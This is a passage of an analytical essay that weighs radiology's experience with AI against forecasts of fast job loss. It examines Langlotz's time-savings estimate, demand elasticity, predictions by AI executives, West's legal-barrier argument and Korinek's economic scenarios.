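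Imaging kept growing after 2008, when Mousa's series ends. Langlotz cites a near doubling of cross-sectional studies, such as CT and MRI, over the past decade, or about 7 percent a year, compared with about 6 percent in Mousa's series. The two figures cover different things, and the study behind the later one concerns hospital inpatients. Still, rapid growth long after the switch to digital suggests that faster reading was only one of several causes. The precedent shows that a large productivity gain can coincide with a growing profession, but not that the gain caused the growth.

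### Langlotz's five-year forecast

Langlotz combines tasks and demand in a forecast for the next five years. He estimates how much each of 15 kinds of AI application would change the time radiologists spend on each of their tasks, using his own judgment where he found no published evidence. He multiplies the effects together and gets a 33 percent reduction in radiologist hours, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. When he assumes that interpretation takes 80 percent of the day, the reduction is 35 percent, so the dispute about how much of the day interpretation takes barely affects his result.

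Two applications account for most of the reduction. Software that drafts reports saves 20 percent of interpretation time in Langlotz's central case. Software that clears normal images without a radiologist removes 50 percent of mammograms and 40 percent of X-rays from the radiologist's list, but only 3 percent of other scans. American rules and insurance contracts are obstacles to the second application, and Langlotz expects resistance to it. Multiplying the effects may also overstate the total, because once software has removed the easy images, the remaining ones will be harder, and a draft report may save less time on them.

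Langlotz nevertheless considers job losses unlikely, because growth in imaging will probably "more than offset" the reduction. His numbers don't quite support this. If each scan takes 33 percent less time, hospitals need 49 percent more scans to keep total hours constant. If the number of scans doubles in ten years, it grows by only 41 percent in five. The table shows the change in total hours at that rate and at the slower British rate of 3.2 percent a year.

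| Reduction from AI | Extra scans needed to offset it | Hours if scans double in a decade | Hours if scans grow 3.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 16% | +22% | +1% |
| 33% | 49% | −5% | −22% |
| 49% | 96% | −28% | −40% |

The doubling applies only to cross-sectional scans, but most of the time saved by software that clears normal images would come from X-rays and mammograms. The only change in volume that Langlotz's model assumes is a 3 percent drop in orders for advanced imaging, because software would advise doctors against unnecessary scans. He acknowledges that his conclusion depends on growth in volume that he did not model and that may not continue.

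His conclusion could still be right. He describes the projected effects as the upper end of a range, since few hospitals will adopt every tool within five years, and scans doubling in a decade would fully offset a reduction below about 29 percent. Unfilled vacancies could also absorb a 5 percent fall in hours without anyone losing a job. The growth he cites began before these tools, so any extra demand from cheaper readings would add to it. An elasticity of about 0.13 would close the gap in his central case at the faster growth rate, compared with about 0.6 at the British rate. Radiologists' jobs may therefore survive the next five years without a Jevons paradox, as long as the number of scans keeps growing for other reasons.

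The gains measured so far are smaller than those in the forecast. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues tested software that drafts X-ray reports at Northwestern's hospitals between November 2023 and April 2024. They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists read with a draft against the same number that the same radiologists had read earlier without one. The average time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5 percent, though the 29-second saving had a wide margin of error of about 21 seconds either way. The radiologists' colleagues reviewed 800 of the reports and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists who did not use the software showed no change over the period, which makes it more likely that the drafts caused the improvement.

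If the same 15.5 percent saving applied to every kind of scan, radiologists would save about 6 percent of their total time using Mousa's estimate of the share spent reading scans, and about 10 percent using Langlotz's. Langlotz expects drafts to save more time on CT and MRI than on X-rays, which is reasonable but so far a guess. Hospitals outside a study may gain less. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*, 75 percent of departments in a 2025 census by Britain's Royal College of Radiologists used AI. Only 24 percent reported a lighter workload from using it to draft reports, and no other use in radiology did better.

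### How long demand can protect jobs

Demand becomes less elastic as a market saturates. Bessen's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* examines American cotton textiles, steel and cars. Jobs in textiles and steel grew for a century or more while machines took over more of the work, then fell sharply. Productivity grew at similar rates in both periods, so Bessen attributes the reversal to demand. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothes, so people bought much more cloth when it became cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts did little to increase sales.

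In Bessen's model, people buy a product only for its most valuable uses when the price is high. Each price cut adds less valuable uses, until few are left to add. Under several common assumptions about how these values are distributed, the elasticity of demand starts above 1 and ends below it, so employment rises and then falls. Doctors have already adopted whole-body CT for trauma patients, so the growth it brought can't be repeated. Radiology's many vacancies suggest that unmet demand remains, but the elasticity of the early 2000s may not hold through the 2030s.

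Even very elastic demand creates human jobs only if people must do part of the extra work. In the formula, h stands for human hours, and if software reads a scan alone, h is zero however many scans doctors order. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulates a labor market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems compete for whole jobs and an AI worker costs 70 percent of a human wage. With an elasticity of 1.5, firms expand from 245 positions to 291, but AI fills so many of them that human unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. In the simple formula, the same elasticity would have meant more human work. At an elasticity of 4, unemployment rises by only 0.7 points, and even at an elasticity of 8, people gain no jobs overall.

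These numbers are not estimates for any real occupation. Fofanah holds wages fixed, assumes an unlimited supply of AI applicants and leaves out the bundling of tasks that may protect radiologists. His elasticity also describes demand for a single firm's product, which usually responds more to price than demand for a whole service does. Even so, demand has to be far more elastic to protect human jobs when AI can fill the new positions itself. Breast screening could become an early test of this. If a program let software such as Vara's report normal mammograms without a radiologist and then invited twice as many women, it would need more radiologists only for the images the software did not clear.

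## How far the case counts against forecasts of fast job loss

Anyone who predicts mass unemployment from AI within a few years has to accept five premises:

1. AI will soon match workers at their tasks.
2. Firms will deploy it on those tasks soon afterwards.
3. Those tasks make up the whole job, or nearly all of it.
4. Demand will not grow enough to keep the same number of people employed.
5. Workers who lose their jobs will not find other work in time.

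The last premise must be true for national unemployment to rise far, but not for an occupation to shrink, because the occupation's former workers may move into other jobs.

### The forecasts and their revisions

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of this kind. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The forecast runs to May 2030 and depends on all five premises. Goldman Sachs's estimate, cited in the CNN article that GRASP Lab reposted, is much milder. It holds that AI, if widely adopted, could displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers while also creating new jobs.

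Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than once. At an event in May 2026, he turned to the Jevons paradox (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the other 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. They all keep their jobs only if customers want about ten times as much. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption". A month later, he suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). In late November, Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, still described him as warning of losses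 among entry-level office workers.

The Decoder's headline, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*, therefore describes Altman, who runs OpenAI, more fairly than Amodei. Altman had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by now, and said he was "delighted to be wrong".

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, set a shorter deadline. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that for people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants, "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 (quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*). The headline of *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) presented this as a forecast about all white-collar work, and Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* describes it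 as a claim that AI would replace office workers. In June Suleyman said AI would automate tasks and not replace whole jobs. His original sentence was also about tasks, so it covered only the first two premises. Hinton made a similar correction nine years after his remarks about radiologists.

### Which premises radiology tests

The radiology case is most directly relevant to deployment. Companies have put hundreds of accurate tools on the market, yet physicians still read the scans, largely because of FDA requirements and malpractice insurance.

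The evidence on capability is harder to use. Hinton's date for AI matching radiologists was too early for the job as a whole, since general-purpose models still score below them on difficult cases. That is a reason to distrust other experts' dates. But it also means that AI could not do radiologists' central task across the full range of cases in the past decade, so the survival of their jobs can't show what will happen once it can.

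Mousa may be right that radiologists have plenty of other work and that doctors would order more scans if scans became faster and cheaper, but these premises have barely been tested. No hospital has handed all its reading to software and then counted how many radiologists it still needed. Drafting software like Northwestern's would save perhaps 10 percent of a radiologist's hours at most. If the number of scans grew at the British rate of 3.2 percent a year, the extra scans would absorb that saving in under four years, even if cheaper reading created no new demand.

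Radiology offers no evidence on whether displaced workers find other jobs in time, because AI has not visibly displaced radiologists.

### What one thriving occupation can show

Gans nevertheless considers the case very informative. Commentators had called radiologists the canary in the coal mine. Gans argues that a live canary is good evidence that the air is safe, but a dead one doesn't prove danger, because it may have died of something other than gas. Similarly, a decline in radiology wouldn't have meant that other jobs were doomed, because radiology was unusually exposed to AI. Its survival, though, should make people more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere.

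How much the radiology case should lower a forecaster's estimate of fast job loss depends on how likely radiologists were to thrive until now even if fast job loss was coming. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking fast job loss is 50 percent likely. She believes radiologists had a 20 percent chance of thriving until now if it was coming, and a 90 percent chance if it wasn't. Bayes' rule then lowers her estimate to 18 percent. If she instead believes the law would have protected radiologists either way, and raises the 20 percent to 80, her estimate falls only to 47 percent. These numbers are invented, but most of the disagreement about radiology is over the probability she raised.

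The economist Noah Smith (2025), in *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*, argues that AI engineers know what their models can do but don't know what radiologists do all day, so they will be slow to build systems for the rest of the job. This is a good reason to discount what the chief executive of an AI company predicts about medicine or law, but a weaker reason to discount predictions about programming, which AI engineers do for a living. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* observes that software engineers and AI researchers have been the first to face the question of how to adapt.

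### West's objection and the replies

In *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, West (2025) rejects the inference from radiology to other jobs. He was responding to a New York Times article that had called radiologists "a telling case study". He gives three reasons why they aren't: patients cannot legally use AI in place of a radiologist, medical providers are not allowed to bill for an AI radiologist, and malpractice insurance does not cover one.

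To check the legal points, West had GPT 5.1 pick ten AI radiology products at random and then verified each one himself. Patients could not legally use any of them. Only one had a billing code, and providers could bill for it only in combination with human labor. The sample is small. If patients could legally use a quarter of all such products, a random ten would still include no product they could use about 6 percent of the time. Also, one of the ten was a tool for ultrasound technicians, not radiologists. But the result fits what the FDA requires of assistive tools.

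A commenter called titotal replied that the realistic threat to radiologists is a hospital that still takes the scans but sends the images to an AI company, so patients were the wrong people to ask about. West answered that the restriction depends on having a license, not on being a patient. The FDA's authorization for the first product on his list, a stroke tool, limits its use to neurovascular specialists and people with similar training. He wasn't sure whether a technician could qualify, but doubted that any business would take the malpractice risk.

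titotal's other point is harder to dismiss. The law may forbid these uses because the software doesn't work well enough, in which case the legal barrier is itself evidence against rapid automation. West conceded that the products are probably not more clearly safe and effective than eyeglasses, but noted how high a bar that is, since American businesses can't supply glasses until a licensed optometrist has examined the patient. Europe's experience suggests that both of them are partly right. A European body cleared ChestLink to report chest X-rays alone in 2022, while American chest X-ray products still need a physician, so accuracy can't be the only obstacle. But Vara had to show how its software would cope with changing equipment before it could work alone, so the rules also respond to real weaknesses.

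Other commenters accepted that radiologists have special protection but doubted that such protection is rare. Nick Laing thinks people greatly underrate how far professions can slow automation by restricting entry to their work, and expects stronger resistance as more livelihoods come under threat. On the forum LessWrong, where West also posted *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, one reader guessed that a "surprisingly narrow set of jobs" would be left after excluding manual jobs, which need better robots to automate, and office jobs that exist because law or custom requires a human. The reader admitted to not having calculated how many that would be.

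The industries in Amodei's 2025 warning were technology, finance, law and consulting. Programmers and consultants generally need no license. Lawyers do, but the license protects the person who signs the advice, not the juniors who prepare it. Lichtenberg makes a related point that growing demand may benefit a law firm's partners while first-year associates lose their document review work. Radiology trainees are better placed than junior staff elsewhere, because a residency is required to enter the profession and hospitals have kept adding residency places. West's objection therefore largely succeeds for entry-level office work.

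He also improves the evidence on radiologists themselves. Because the number of training places limits the supply of radiologists, a fall in demand might lower their pay without changing headcount. Pay has kept rising, which Fortune attributes to a shortage of radiologists. Pay is therefore a better measure than headcount, and it confirms that AI has not reduced demand for radiologists, though we can infer little from it about other workers.

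### Jobs that differ from radiology

Mousa's own counterexample is content moderation, in which platforms remove posts that break their rules. Her figures of 94 percent for Facebook and 98 percent for Instagram are shares of decisions automated, not of jobs lost. For people to have as much work as before, the total number of decisions must have grown about seventeenfold on Facebook, where they still make 6 percent, and fiftyfold on Instagram, where they make 2 percent. Social networks may well have grown that much since people did the checking by hand, so the example is stronger evidence of fast deployment than of job loss.

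Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, offered a more general test in a post on X responding to Mousa's essay. According to Blockchain News's summary of the post, he expects jobs to change sooner if their tasks are short, rote and independent of one another, need little outside context, and can tolerate mistakes. Even in those jobs, he expects AI to be used first as a tool, with people shifting toward monitoring and supervision.

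Moderating a post meets all five conditions fairly well, since a user can appeal a wrong removal. Reading a normal screening mammogram meets most of them but is not forgiving of errors, and it is the reading task that European regulators have now let software do alone. Junior office work varies. Document review is rote and easy to divide, and a senior colleague can catch errors, but advising a client depends on context that nobody has written down.

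Better AI will loosen some of these conditions. Software that can work for hours and look up what it needs doesn't require short or closed tasks, but the harm a mistake does still depends on the job. Karpathy's list is a useful guide to which jobs change first, but a forecaster using it over five years should expect "short" and "closed" to exclude fewer jobs each year.

The same distinction matters when using a decade of narrow radiology models to predict the effects of general agents, AI systems that carry out many kinds of work on a computer. A general agent can attempt a new task without a new product, so the slow spread of models that each detect a single finding is a poor guide to how fast general agents will spread. A reader of the Works in Progress essay made a similar argument about institutions, expecting AI to affect software developers differently because they lack radiologists'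 legal protection.

Where those protections exist, a more general system may even lengthen the wait. Its developer will find it harder to prove to the FDA that the software screens out cases it can't handle reliably if there are no clear limits on what it is used for. Even DeepHealth's broadly trained model received clearance for only four categories of findings.

### The labor market in 2026

National figures show no widespread job loss so far. Lichtenberg reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not significantly affected the American labor market. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, so it would have to more than double to reach the bottom of Amodei's range. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among other workers. However, hiring had weakened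 for young people in exposed roles, the group Amodei warned about. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, call the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations mixed. In all three scenarios of their model, which McCrory helped build, almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, so the lack of widespread job loss in 2026 can't refute a forecast for 2030. Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

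### Forecasts of transformative AI

Some forecasts go beyond job loss to transformative AI, which would change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Economists disagree widely about how much AI will affect the economy. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include growth as high as 18 percent a year.

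The model by Korinek and his colleagues at Anthropic lets us see which assumptions radiology can inform. Its inputs include how many tasks AI can affect, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it automates a task instead of helping a person with it, and how many new human tasks appear. The table gives the results for 2030. The figures for workers' share of income, which is about 60 percent today, come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*.

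| Scenario | GDP compared with no AI | Workers' share of income | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | 59.4% | Unemployment up 0.1 points |
| Substantial | +8.3% | 56.1% | Knowledge jobs down 4% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | 45.2% | Nearly one in five knowledge workers unemployed |

Knowledge workers make up about 62 percent of the model's workforce, so the extreme scenario implies national unemployment of roughly 11 or 12 percent. Even the low end of Amodei's range thus requires something like the most extreme future his own company's economists modeled, in which AI does almost half of today's knowledge work, and they don't estimate how likely that future is.

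In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of that work without it. Radiology is good evidence that this lag in deployment can persist and that firms may use capable software to assist people. It isn't evidence about how many tasks AI will be able to do, because hospitals' purchasing decisions don't determine how fast AI improves. The model has only two groups of occupations, so it can't account for the legal protection that radiologists have and copywriters lack.

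Radiology is also relevant to bottlenecks, the human tasks that hold back output after AI has taken over the rest. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* stresses that automating most tasks affects growth very differently from automating all of them. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, a task's share of spending is proportional to its relative cost raised to the power 1 − σ, where σ, set at 0.5, measures how easily one task substitutes for another. If AI cuts a task's relative cost to a quarter, the task's share of spending falls by half. Tasks that remain expensive, which could include consulting a surgeon about a difficult scan, then take up a larger share.

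Such tasks protect wages only while AI can't do them. Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can do and machines reach it. Wages may fall before machines reach that limit if automation outpaces investment in capital. We can't tell from radiologists' experience with narrow software whether there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can do.

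The lessons from radiology apply least to research inside AI companies. A new model needs no approval from a licensing board or malpractice insurer to be used there, and the developer is also the customer. How much this matters depends on whether AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory conceded that standard economic models allow for runaway growth if AI begins to automate innovation, though McCrory doesn't expect it on Amodei's timeline.

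Bottlenecks may slow this work too. Korinek and colleagues assume that physical tasks hold research back, and in their model AI's effect on innovation raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030. They call this estimate a likely lower bound, and more than one reviewer said it might be too low. If the reviewers are right, AI could improve quickly while hospitals continue to adopt it slowly.

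Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect that kind of split. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. Imas worries that change may come faster than workers and institutions can adjust. The radiology case supports Kapoor and his colleagues, though it comes from a profession with unusually strong institutions. It doesn't rule out the outcome Imas fears, because hospitals have not yet had to adjust to software that reads most scans alone.
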